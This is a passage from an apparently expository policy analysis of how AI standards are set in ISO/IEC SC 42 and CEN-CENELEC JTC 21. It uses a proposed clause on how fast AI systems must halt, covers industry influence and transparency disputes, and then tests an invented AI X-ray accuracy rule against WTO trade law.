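Forty countries are voting on a limit for how long an AI system may take to obey a halt command. The first country will accept a limit of 1 second or longer, the second 2 seconds or longer, and so on up to the fortieth, which will accept only 40 seconds or longer. Each country votes for any limit it can accept.

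| Proposed limit | Votes in favour | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 | 38 | Fails |
| 20 seconds | 20 | 20 | Fails |
| 29 seconds | 29 | 11 | Fails |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 10 | Passes |
| 40 seconds | 40 | 0 | Passes |

The strictest limit that can pass is 30 seconds. Country 30 is pivotal because a proposal needs its vote but not those of the ten more reluctant countries. The committee would have to go up to 40 seconds only if the rules required unanimity. Under the existing rules, the strictest possible limit would still be 30 seconds even if country 40 demanded an hour.

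In the model, BSI would have to win over five countries to tighten the text to 25 seconds, and 28 countries to reach its own two seconds.

A small change in the number of reluctant countries can decide the outcome. If ten countries reject any time limit, the other 30 can outvote them and choose two seconds. If 11 reject it, no time limit can pass. "Lowest common denominator" is a fair description when many countries are reluctant, but a single reluctant country cannot weaken the text by its vote alone.

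Real committees are more complicated. Countries vote on whole documents, so a country that dislikes the halt clause might accept it to get a logging clause it wants. Strict countries can also block limits they consider too weak. If 11 countries refuse any limit above ten seconds and another 11 refuse any limit below twenty, no limit can pass, which suits the countries that never wanted one. Chairs usually seek wider agreement than the ballot requires, which moves the text from country 30's position towards country 40's.

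### Decisions before the ballot

Most arguments about wording take place in the working group and the committee, where the aim is consensus. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leaders decide whether there is consensus, which interests count as "concerned interests" in each case, and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. The leaders must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may be enough to send it to the enquiry.

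Under these rules, a few companies that oppose the halt clause can't veto it, but BSI's expert also can't veto a working group decision to delete it. The expert should state the objection at a minuted meeting, because an informal objection doesn't count as sustained opposition and would be a poor basis for an appeal. BSI can also submit the clause as a national comment, which the committee has to respond to. If BSI and one other P-member disagree with the secretariat's plan to revise a draft or move it forward, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting.

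The committee chair can skip the committee stage if the working group's experts already agree. This saves months but removes countries' main opportunity to comment before the enquiry. ISO/IEC tell chairs not to skip the stage if doing so could compromise consensus or quality.

BSI's best opportunity comes even earlier, when it writes the proposal. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five P-members must approve the project and nominate experts for it, so BSI needs active allies from the start. The proposal also sets the scope, and if that includes "requirements for halting AI systems", opponents have to justify any change. If it covers only "guidance on human oversight", adding a mandatory time limit later would probably count as an expansion or a significant technical change, which needs a two-thirds vote.

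### How committees weaken a clause

Opponents can usually weaken a clause without deleting it, by suggesting a change that keeps the subject in the document but removes most of the obligation. They can usually offer a respectable reason for the change. The table shows how BSI's clause might be weakened in this way.

| Change | What the document might then contain | The argument for it |
|---|---|---|
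| "Shall" becomes "should" | "The system should cease all action within two seconds." | Some systems can't stop that fast. |
| The number disappears | "The system shall cease all action promptly." | Safe stopping times differ between industries. |
| The duty moves to the organisation | "The provider shall define and document a stopping time." | The provider knows its system best. |
| The clause moves to an informative annex | An example of a system that stops within two seconds | Readers want an illustration, and one number won't suit everyone. |
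| The scope becomes narrower | The original clause, but only for industrial machinery | The committee has evidence only for machinery. |
| The document becomes a Technical Report | A survey of how companies halt their systems | The field is changing too fast for rules. |

Some of these changes weaken the requirement more than others. A narrower scope keeps the full obligation for the systems still covered. A Technical Specification, unlike a Technical Report, can still say "shall". If BSI has to concede something, it should offer a narrower scope or a Technical Specification before it accepts "should" or an informative annex, which imposes no duty.

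Sometimes the objection is correct. A delivery drone that ceased all action within two seconds would fall out of the sky. Changing "shall" to "should" would solve that problem by releasing every other system from the duty as well. An exception would be better:

> The system shall stop all action within two seconds of an operator's halt command. If the provider has shown that stopping at once would endanger people, the system shall instead begin a tested shutdown procedure within those two seconds.

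This version answers the drone maker's objection and keeps the time limit, which a tester can still check with a stopwatch. It also shows which opponents were worried about drones and which didn't want a limit.

### Documented cases in AI

Few such cases in AI standards are public. Under CEN-CENELEC's regulations, working documents should not go outside the bodies that cooperate in the work, so outsiders can't normally compare one draft with the next. The best account is *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying. The group interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards, several of whom spoke anonymously.

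One anonymous expert, who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21, said that SC 42's texts often remained recommendations because technology companies lobbied for it. "Requirements cost industry a lot of money," the expert said. Few documents in SC 42's catalogue are presented as requirements, which is consistent with lobbying but also with members thinking the subject was too immature. One anonymous account isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

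The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better documented. According to the same expert, American participants and large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use the standard as the quality management system for the AI Act. That would have replaced duties concerning the product with duties concerning the organisation. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, said on the record that the two "do not fit together very well". JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, rather than use it unchanged. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

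The third case concerns ISO's definition of risk, which covers possible gains as well as harms. According to the expert, nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The inherited definition would have changed what JTC 21's clauses meant, even though no committee had weakened their wording.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Neither CEN nor CENELEC publishes a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people, most by searching LinkedIn for anyone who said they were involved or whom others described as involved, and a few from conference biographies and similar pages.

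| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one representative. Nearly a quarter came from American companies, a few of which had several. Microsoft and IBM had four each, as did China's Huawei.

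The European Commission later cited a different result. In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the committee's experts a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The detailed results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform closed to the public.

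Both results could be accurate. The most obvious explanation is that they classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as corporate, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire may well tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in the first count were reclassified as non-corporate, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%.

The two counts may also have missed different people. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57 if all 143 people it found were really members. If there were exactly 200 experts, the share working for corporations or consultancies could be anywhere from 39% (if none of the missing 57 did) to 68% (if all of them did). Consultants have an obvious reason to advertise such work, although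 Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. The questionnaire has a similar weakness, because people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer it.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, while noting that it had no official figures. A year later it cited the questionnaire as evidence that other groups made up more than half. The membership may have changed in between, but outsiders cannot tell without published categories and response rates. Industry is probably the largest single group, and whether it has a majority seems to depend on how consultants are classified.

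### National committees and repeated voices

A headcount of JTC 21 doesn't show who controls the votes, because experts draft and countries vote. Each national standards body has a "mirror committee" that follows the European or international committee and decides the country's position. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained membership information for three of them:

- **France:** more than half of the members came from industry, 18% from research and 4% from civil society.
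- **Britain:** more than half of the 89 members came from industry, about a fifth from academia, and two people from civil society.
- **The Netherlands:** 30 of the 52 members came from industry.

These figures are more useful than the LinkedIn count because they come from the national bodies' own information and cover the people who decide how a country votes. But they cover only three countries, and membership numbers overstate how many people are active. An official on one national AI committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote any of it.

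A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries expressed similar views. This looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". A small company or charity normally has a say through only one national body.

In the ISO example, a company that wants to block a clause has to influence 11 national positions. Offices in 11 countries don't guarantee that, because the company still has to persuade each mirror committee, where its competitors and customers may disagree. But it can make the same argument to all 11 committees, and some of them may have only a handful of active members.

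Company employees also fill influential roles. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position the national committee agreed on, but the person who chairs the discussion at home or speaks for the country abroad can still affect which points get attention. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next meeting was at a university in Bath.

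### Delegations to SC 42

Less information is available about SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that its chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm and that its working group heads, who judge when their group has reached consensus, included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. People who had worked in both committees described SC 42's participants as almost entirely from large technology companies, but nobody has published a count that could confirm this. The most recent broad study that Corporate Europe Observatory could find dates from 2004 and covers ISO as a whole. In that study, industry and consultants made up half the participants, and non-governmental organisations 3%.

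The editors of a document may have more influence than anyone else on its first wording. In a list of JTC 21's projects, Corporate Europe Observatory found seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor, and six of the seven editors worked for companies. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, so an SC 42 editor's choices can carry over into a European draft before European experts start writing. Editors still have to carry out the group's decisions, but if a company supplies its internal policy as a first draft, the other members have to argue for each change.

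### What participation costs

The main burden is time. Following one standard takes years of meetings, and an organisation that wants to influence several working groups needs several experts. National bodies also charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Large companies have staff who have done this work for 20 years.

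EU law tries to compensate for this. Regulation 1025/2012 provides for European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can take part in the discussions but can't vote. The table shows their average annual EU funding for all their standards work, not only AI, and what the European Commission said about their activity in JTC 21.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding per year | Activity in JTC 21 |
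|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mainly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

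The total is about €4.2 million a year, and it covers many subjects besides AI. The Commission cited its own evaluation, which found that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the funding was often insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant can pay for the meetings ETUC attends now but be too small to send someone to all the others.

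Some of these organisations have real influence. Small Business Standards (SBS) leads the group writing the risk management standard, one of the most important documents for the AI Act. But its members are businesses, and a small company that sells hiring software may want lighter duties as much as Microsoft does. ANEC and ETUC have a clearer interest in strict clauses. The Commission also named 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active participants, and said that AI standards had attracted far more experts in fundamental rights than standards for other product safety laws.

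Representatives of consumers and workers have less influence in SC 42 than in JTC 21. The European organisations have no automatic right to take part in SC 42, and Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part would double the resources they need. If a clause starts as an SC 42 draft, these organisations may first see it after SC 42 has made the main decisions.

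A public-interest group with one expert would do best to choose a single clause and start early, in the working group, where experts can change the text and need good arguments more than votes. At the ballot, the group would have to persuade national bodies, and it may have members on only a few of their mirror committees.

### Undisclosed affiliations and the Ombudsman

Even participants may not know whom a colleague works for. According to the European Commission, the members' list on CEN-CENELEC's platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Consultants don't have to name their clients publicly. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting also must not reveal who else was involved, unless they have consent or the official minutes include it.

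Confidentiality has some benefits, since an engineer may admit a weakness in their employer's product more readily if the remark won't appear in a newspaper. That is a reason to keep remarks anonymous, but only a weak reason to hide the list of employers.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

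The Commission replied that draft standards are not part of EU law until it cites them in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It added that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. It also rejected copying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude every company that supplies AI systems.

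That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to the request for disclosure, because requiring consultants to name their clients would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president in April 2026 that important transparency issues remained. She pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

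In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It was also working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

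The decision clears the Commission, whose conduct was the subject of the inquiry. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, so the decision does not prove that JTC 21 is balanced. It also does not support the accusation that companies control the process. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission can follow them only as far as CEN and CENELEC cooperate or EU law lets it insist.

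### Do corporate seats produce weak clauses?

Industry capture means that companies control the rules that govern them and use that control to their own advantage. A count of committee seats can't prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that a convincing case has to show what the public interest required, that the rules moved away from it, and that the industry intended and caused the move.

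The case that either AI committee was captured is incomplete. For JTC 21, the AI Act provides a public benchmark, and ISO/IEC 42001 fell short of it. There is testimony that companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, but they failed. For SC 42, the texts are weak, but no law specifies what they should have contained, and there is little public evidence about who removed what.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of American and European companies to argue that international standard-setting creates winners and losers even when it appears purely technical. They argued that a company's influence in ISO and IEC depends heavily on its national standards system. A well-organised system gives companies early information and a single voice, which helps them intervene while the text is still easy to change. Büthe and Mattli found that the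 more fragmented American system put American companies at a disadvantage.

Their theory supports the concern about who writes the first draft, but it mainly explains why one country's companies do better than another's, so it is less useful for predicting whether companies will prevail over consumers. Multinationals also complicate the theory, because an American company with a German branch can work through DIN and benefit from the German system. This may be why large American companies appear so influential in JTC 21.

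The strongest evidence that committee membership affects a standard's content comes from people inside the process. Hallensleben, who had no obvious reason to embarrass his own committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders preferred standards that "focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said that companies contribute their internal policies to the drafting because a standard close to those policies is easier to follow. Neither statement shows how often companies get the standards they want.

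Committees full of companies also produce strict standards. Industry engineers were heavily involved in IEC 61508, which sets numerical limits on dangerous failures, and Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft China's pass marks for chatbots. Companies can have good reasons to want a strict clause. A robot maker whose machines already stop in one second might welcome a two-second limit that its cheaper rivals can't meet. A hospital that buys AI would probably like the standard to put duties on the supplier. A drafter who assumes that all companies want the same thing will overlook possible allies.

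Comparing SC 42 with JTC 21 suggests that the legal setting also matters. Many of the same companies take part in both. In SC 42, a recommendation is an acceptable result. In JTC 21, the Commission reviews the drafts and only requirements can help give companies a presumption of conformity, so a company that wants this legal benefit has a reason to accept some "shall" clauses. The comparison is imperfect because JTC 21 also has more civil society participants, but it counts against the idea that corporate seats alone determine the text.

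The Commission responds to the complaint about corporate dominance by saying that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is partly convincing. Engineers who build warehouse robots know how quickly an arm can stop without throwing its load, and a committee without them might choose a limit that causes accidents. But they have no special authority to decide how many injuries are acceptable, so a committee can ask them what is technically possible and leave that decision to people who don't sell the product.

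Even the technical advice needs checking. If a manufacturer says that its robots can't stop in two seconds, a consumer representative with no laboratory can't test the claim. Public money might therefore help BSI's clause more if it funded independent tests instead of another committee seat.

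## Checking the requirement against trade law

A government that can't get its limit into an international standard can write it into national law instead. If the law affects imports, other countries can challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), mainly under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), in force since 1995. Members have to use international standards where relevant ones exist, but under the agreement's preamble each country may also protect health and safety "at the levels it considers appropriate". These two principles conflict when the international standard provides less protection than a country wants.

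Suppose Canada adopts this invented rule for X-ray machines with built-in software that detects fractures:

> The machine shall miss none of 299 fractures that an independent tester draws at random from recent X-rays at Canadian hospitals. It shall report a fracture in no more than 50 of 500 X-rays of unbroken bones drawn in the same way.

If a machine finds all 299 fractures, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. A Japanese manufacturer objects that Canada should accept its certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management-system standard. SC 42 has published nothing that limits how many fractures a machine may miss. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so the manufacturer asks Japan to bring one.

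### What kind of measure is it?

Under the agreement, a technical regulation is a mandatory document that sets product characteristics or related production methods. A standard covers the same subjects but is voluntary. A conformity assessment procedure is any procedure for checking that a product meets a technical regulation or standard. Canada's limit on missed fractures is a technical regulation, while the sampling and the independent test are a conformity assessment procedure. Separate articles govern regulations and assessment procedures, so Canada could successfully defend the limit and still lose a challenge to the test.

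Under the test set by the WTO's Appellate Body, a measure is a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, lays down characteristics of that product, and is mandatory. Azevedo (2025), in *From Transparency to Standards*, reports the trade lawyer Marta Soprana's view that the EU's AI Act meets all three conditions. Azevedo is less certain, because many of the Act's duties depend on how risky a system's use is, which may not be a characteristic of the product. In a 2014 dispute about seal products, the Appellate Body looked for a sufficient connection between a production method and the product's own characteristics. In a 2024 report on palm oil, a WTO panel took a broader view and accepted that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a biofuel.

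Canada's rule is plainly a technical regulation because it limits what the machine does. A duty to appoint an AI risk officer has a much weaker connection to the machine and might fall outside the TBT Agreement altogether. Oddly, this duty is therefore harder to challenge under the agreement, even though it protects patients less.

A government can't escape the agreement just by calling its measure voluntary. American shops could sell tuna without a label, but a producer who wanted to print "dolphin-safe" on the tin had to meet conditions set by law. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), a case brought by Mexico, the Appellate Body held that these conditions were a technical regulation because the law left no other way to make the claim. A law that reserved the words "safety-tested AI" for systems that meet a particular standard could also be a technical regulation. China's pass marks for chatbots are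 in a recommended standard, but a complainant could point to the compulsory registration they support.

The TBT Agreement does not cover the specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases, which fall under a separate agreement on procurement. If a Canadian ministry merely refused to buy machines that failed the test, Japan would have to base any challenge on the procurement agreement.

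### Is the AI system a product or a service?

The TBT Agreement covers only products, and an X-ray machine is one. If hospitals instead uploaded their X-rays to a server in Japan and paid for each reading, they would be buying a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would apply. A chatbot that people use through a website is probably a service as well. WTO members have never agreed how to classify software that customers download, so it is unclear whether a downloadable AI model is a product or a service.

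GATS leaves more room for strict rules. A country must treat foreign suppliers as well as its own companies only in the service sectors it has agreed to open, subject to any conditions it listed. GATS does not generally require countries to base their rules on international standards, though a panel judging some kinds of domestic regulation has to take account of the international standards the country applies. GATS also has exceptions for health and safety.

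One law can fall under both agreements. Benifei (2026), a member of the European Parliament, writes in the discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that AI affects trade in goods, services and data flows. The EU notified its AI Act under the TBT Agreement even though the draft covered systems that are not part of any physical product, but notifying a law does not concede that the agreement applies to all of it. A drafter whose rule covers both the machine and the online version should check it against the TBT Agreement first, because its obligations are stricter.

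### Which texts count as international standards?

Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but it does not list the bodies whose standards qualify.

The Appellate Body applied that definition in *US–Tuna II*. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition of "dolphin-safe" from an international dolphin conservation agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a new country could join that agreement only if the existing parties unanimously invited it.

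ISO and IEC almost certainly pass this test, so SC 42's standards can count. CEN and CENELEC do not, because they are European, and neither does NIST. The ruling also creates a problem for the proposal that a small group of government testing institutes should agree on strict tests for frontier models. If countries can join the group only by invitation, no WTO member has to use its tests, and a member that does use them can't claim to be following an international standard. The group could solve this by handing its tests to ISO after finishing the technical work, though the ISO committee might then weaken them.

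The Appellate Body also relied on six principles for international standards. The WTO's TBT Committee, where all members meet, adopted them in 2000. A standards body that follows these principles has a better claim to be recognised as a source of international standards. The middle column below follows the summary by Locks, a WTO lawyer, in *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (2023).

| Principle | What it asks for | SC 42's position |
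|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Access to proposals and time to comment | National standards bodies have 12 weeks at the enquiry |
| Openness | All WTO members can take part at every stage | Any ISO or IEC member can join |
| Impartiality and consensus | No bias towards a country, region or supplier | Company employees head several working groups |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet regulatory needs and are based on performance | Few requirements and no performance limits |
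| Coherence | No overlap with other international bodies | ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also publishes AI standards |
| Development dimension | Help for developing countries to take part | A third of members were developing countries in 2023 |

A government's best arguments for disregarding an SC 42 text are in the third and fourth rows. Azevedo found few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia, but the principles mostly concern whether countries can take part, so low membership from those regions alone probably wouldn't disqualify the committee.

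The agreement's definition of a standard also includes guidelines, so Japan could cite SC 42's risk management guidance even though it contains no requirements that anyone could breach. The duty extends to standards whose completion is "imminent", so a country planning its own law on AI logging would be unwise to ignore SC 42's final draft on the subject.

### Using a standard "as a basis"

In *EC–Sardines* (2002), the leading case on Article 2.4, Peru successfully challenged an EU regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exports a related Pacific species. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, had a standard that let sellers call such fish sardines if they added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines".

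The Appellate Body decided several points that matter for AI:

- **The link must be close.** One text is the basis for another only if there is a very strong and very close relationship between them. A regulation that contradicts the standard does not meet this condition. The EU's regulation banned a name that the Codex standard allowed.
- **Exceptions exist for poor standards.** A country may depart from a standard that is "ineffective" or "inappropriate" for its legitimate objective. As Azevedo explains the ruling, an ineffective standard does not accomplish the objective, and an inappropriate one is not specially suitable for it.
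- **The complainant has the burden of proof.** Peru had to show that the Codex standard was effective and appropriate. It managed to do so, partly because the evidence did not establish that Europeans associated the word "sardines" only with the European species.
- **Consensus isn't essential.** The EU argued that Codex had not adopted the standard by consensus. The Appellate Body held that the standard could count anyway.

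Because of the last point, even if BSI voted against a weak SC 42 standard on halting AI systems, another government could still cite that standard against a stricter British law. The ruling is older than *US–Tuna II*, which gave the six principles more legal weight, so an objection based on lack of consensus might do better today, but relying on it would still be risky.

### Does ISO/IEC 42001 block Canada's test?

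Canada would first argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is not relevant, because it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, while the Canadian rule limits a machine's errors. Japan would reply that the agreement covers processes as well as product characteristics, and that managing risk is part of making a safe machine. A panel could accept either argument.

If ISO/IEC 42001 is relevant, Canada would have trouble showing that it based its rule on the standard, since nothing in the rule comes from it. Canada could point out that the rule and the standard do not contradict each other, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide what risk is acceptable, and an organisation can adopt the legal limit. But avoiding a contradiction is only the minimum, and the Appellate Body wanted a close relationship between the rule and the standard.

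Canada's best argument is that ISO/IEC 42001 is ineffective. The standard contains no performance test, so a manufacturer can hold a valid certificate even if its machine misses one fracture in five. Japan would have to prove that such a standard achieves Canada's objective. Canada could add that the European Commission found the same standard unsuitable for the AI Act. A panel would not have to follow the Commission, but the finding shows that Canada did not invent its doubts to keep out Japanese machines.

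The result depends heavily on how Canada describes its objective. If the law's stated purpose is "to promote trustworthy AI in medicine", Japan can reasonably argue that a management system does that. If the purpose is to protect patients from untreated fractures, the certificate looks much less useful. Panels also look at a law's design and don't have to accept the government's stated purpose, so that purpose should match the law's actual requirements.

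Canada could strengthen its position by adopting the method and definitions in SC 42's document on measuring how well systems classify things, and adding the missing limit. It would then depart from international practice only where no international text sets a limit.

### What the presumption adds

A country gets some legal protection if its regulation closely follows an international standard. Under Article 2.5, a panel presumes that such a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the complainant has to rebut that presumption. Azevedo notes that the panel in the challenge to Australia's plain packaging for tobacco required a close connection with the standard, so borrowing a few passages is not enough.

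The presumption also covers only the objectives named in the agreement: national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting health, safety, animals, plants and the environment. The list is open-ended, so governments can pursue other legitimate objectives, but the presumption doesn't apply to those. A rule to stop hiring software from discriminating against women might therefore be lawful but have less protection than a rule about fractures.

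Canada's objective is on the list, but its rule does not follow ISO/IEC 42001, so Canada can't use the presumption. That alone does not put Canada in breach, because Japan would still have to prove that the rule discriminates or restricts trade more than necessary.

### Discrimination and unnecessary restrictions

Article 2.1 requires a country to treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic products or imports from elsewhere. A rule can violate this requirement without mentioning nationality. Mexico's fleet often caught tuna by surrounding dolphins with nets, because the two swim together in the eastern Pacific. The American conditions dealt fully with that method, but not with dolphin deaths caused by the methods other fleets used in other oceans. The Appellate Body therefore decided that the United States had not been even-handed.

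The United States responded to the trade case by tightening the conditions for the other fleets, which made the requirement stricter overall, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised rules in 2018. A country that loses a discrimination case over an AI rule can also extend the rule to the companies it had favoured.

Canada's rule could be challenged under Article 2.1 in two ways. If Canada exempted software that its own hospitals had developed, Japan would have an easy case. The random sample could also favour a local manufacturer if most of the X-rays came from its machines and had the same resolution and contrast as the images it used to train its software. Foreign machines might then fail because of picture quality, even if they were just as good at finding fractures.

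Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective is not met. A panel looks at how much the rule contributes to the objective and how much it restricts trade, and usually compares it with alternatives. An alternative counts against the rule only if it restricts trade less, is reasonably available and contributes as much to the objective. Mexico proposed that the United States let Mexico's preferred dolphin-safe label appear alongside the American one. The Appellate Body rejected this because the second label would have protected dolphins less.

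Japan might propose these alternatives to the Canadian rule:

| Alternative | Would it protect patients as well? |
|---|---|
| Accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | No, because a certified company can sell an inaccurate machine |
| Require manufacturers to publish their error rates | Probably not, because hospitals could still buy a poor machine |
| Let manufacturers run the test themselves | Probably not, because they could choose easy X-rays |
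| Let a competent Japanese laboratory run the same test | Yes, if it uses a comparable sample |

The last alternative poses the greatest legal risk for Canada, because the TBT Agreement also requires members to accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. If Canada insisted on a Canadian laboratory without a good reason, it could lose a dispute over the testing requirement even if the limit itself was lawful.

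The testing must also be no stricter than necessary to give Canada adequate confidence. The tester needs 299 fractures for 95% confidence and 688 for 99.9%. Canada could defend the larger sample for a machine that works without a radiologist, but would find that harder if a doctor checks every image.

A few additions would make the rule much easier to defend:

> A laboratory in any country may carry out the test if a recognised accreditation body has confirmed its competence. The tester shall draw the X-rays from at least ten hospitals that together use machines from at least five manufacturers. The rule applies equally to software developed by hospitals.

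None of these sentences allows a machine to miss more fractures. The rule already sets a performance requirement rather than a design requirement, as the agreement, ISO and IEC all prefer.

### When a standards body writes the rule

If Canada left the limit to a national standards body and made it voluntary, Articles 2.1 to 2.5 would not apply directly. The agreement has a code of good practice for standards bodies instead. A body that follows the code must not discriminate or create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and it must give interested parties in other WTO countries at least 60 days to comment on a draft. It must also explain why it needs to deviate from an international standard if a foreign standards body that has accepted the code asks. Governments must ensure that their own central standards bodies comply, and take reasonable measures to make private and regional bodies comply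 too.

Like Article 2.4, the code requires the use of international standards, but it includes "an insufficient level of protection" among the reasons for departing from them. Article 2.4 mentions only climate, geography and technological problems. A standards body therefore has an explicit right to reject SC 42's work as too weak. A government would have to base that right on the more general words "ineffective or inappropriate". Article 2.4 introduces its examples with "for instance", so other reasons are possible, but a lawyer for Japan would certainly bring up the difference.

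This gives a government a reason to start with a voluntary national standard. The standards body can record why the international text doesn't protect people enough, and the government can rely on that record if it later makes the limit compulsory. The government would have to check the rule again at that point, because the stricter articles would apply.

### AI rules before the TBT Committee

A country must notify other members of a draft technical regulation if it may significantly affect trade and either departs from a relevant international standard or covers something for which none exists. The country must do this while it can still change the draft, and it must take written comments into account. Canada would have to notify other members of its X-ray rule, but if the safety problem were urgent, it could adopt the rule first and notify them immediately afterwards. Other members must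 also be notified of American states' technical regulations, unless these are essentially the same as a federal regulation of which the United States has already notified them.

If comments don't resolve the matter, another member can raise a "specific trade concern" at the TBT Committee. According to Azevedo, members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products by June 2025 and raised about 50 concerns over them. The measures covered products such as drones, self-driving vehicles, medical software and AI. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, used a narrower definition and counted 47 such concerns. China, the EU and the United States were the most prominent participants.

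The EU's AI Act is the best-documented AI case:

- **11 November 2021:** The EU notified the draft, about seven months after the Commission had proposed it. The notification described the draft as limited to the minimum necessary requirements.
- **March 2022:** China raised a trade concern. It called the definition of an AI system too broad and asked the EU to drop the authorities' right to see source code. The EU answered that its definition built on the OECD's, and that authorities would need a reasoned request to see the code.
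- **November 2022 and 2023:** China questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the penalties. The EU compared the penalties with those in its data protection law.

EU legislators later narrowed both provisions China had criticised in March 2022. Under the final Act, authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other ways of checking have been exhausted or proved insufficient. European companies and governments had also lobbied over the draft, so nobody can say how much China's intervention contributed.

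In June 2023 China raised a concern about a related European law, the EU's proposed cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements (WTO, *New Specific Trade Concerns*, 2023). It also commented on a proposal to let the Commission write common specifications under several product laws, and the EU replied in writing (European Union, 2026). Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, so foreign companies have reason to watch them.

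These exchanges can work. Lachmann mentions that China abandoned one of its cybersecurity measures after other members raised concerns. But he also found many concerns in which governments had stopped discussing technical issues and simply repeated their political positions. Azevedo, who is more optimistic about the committee, still describes its discussions of digital rules as rather superficial. Governments settle many issues privately, so outsiders often can't tell whether a safety requirement became weaker.

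### Source code and the auditor

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding a product's source code, the instructions that programmers write, before allowing the product to be sold. Companies want this protection because a government could pass the code to a local competitor. The exceptions in these agreements determine what an auditor can see.

| Agreement | What it protects | Main exceptions |
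|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact (2018) | Source code of mass-market software | Software for critical infrastructure; governments can also require changes to code that breaks the law |
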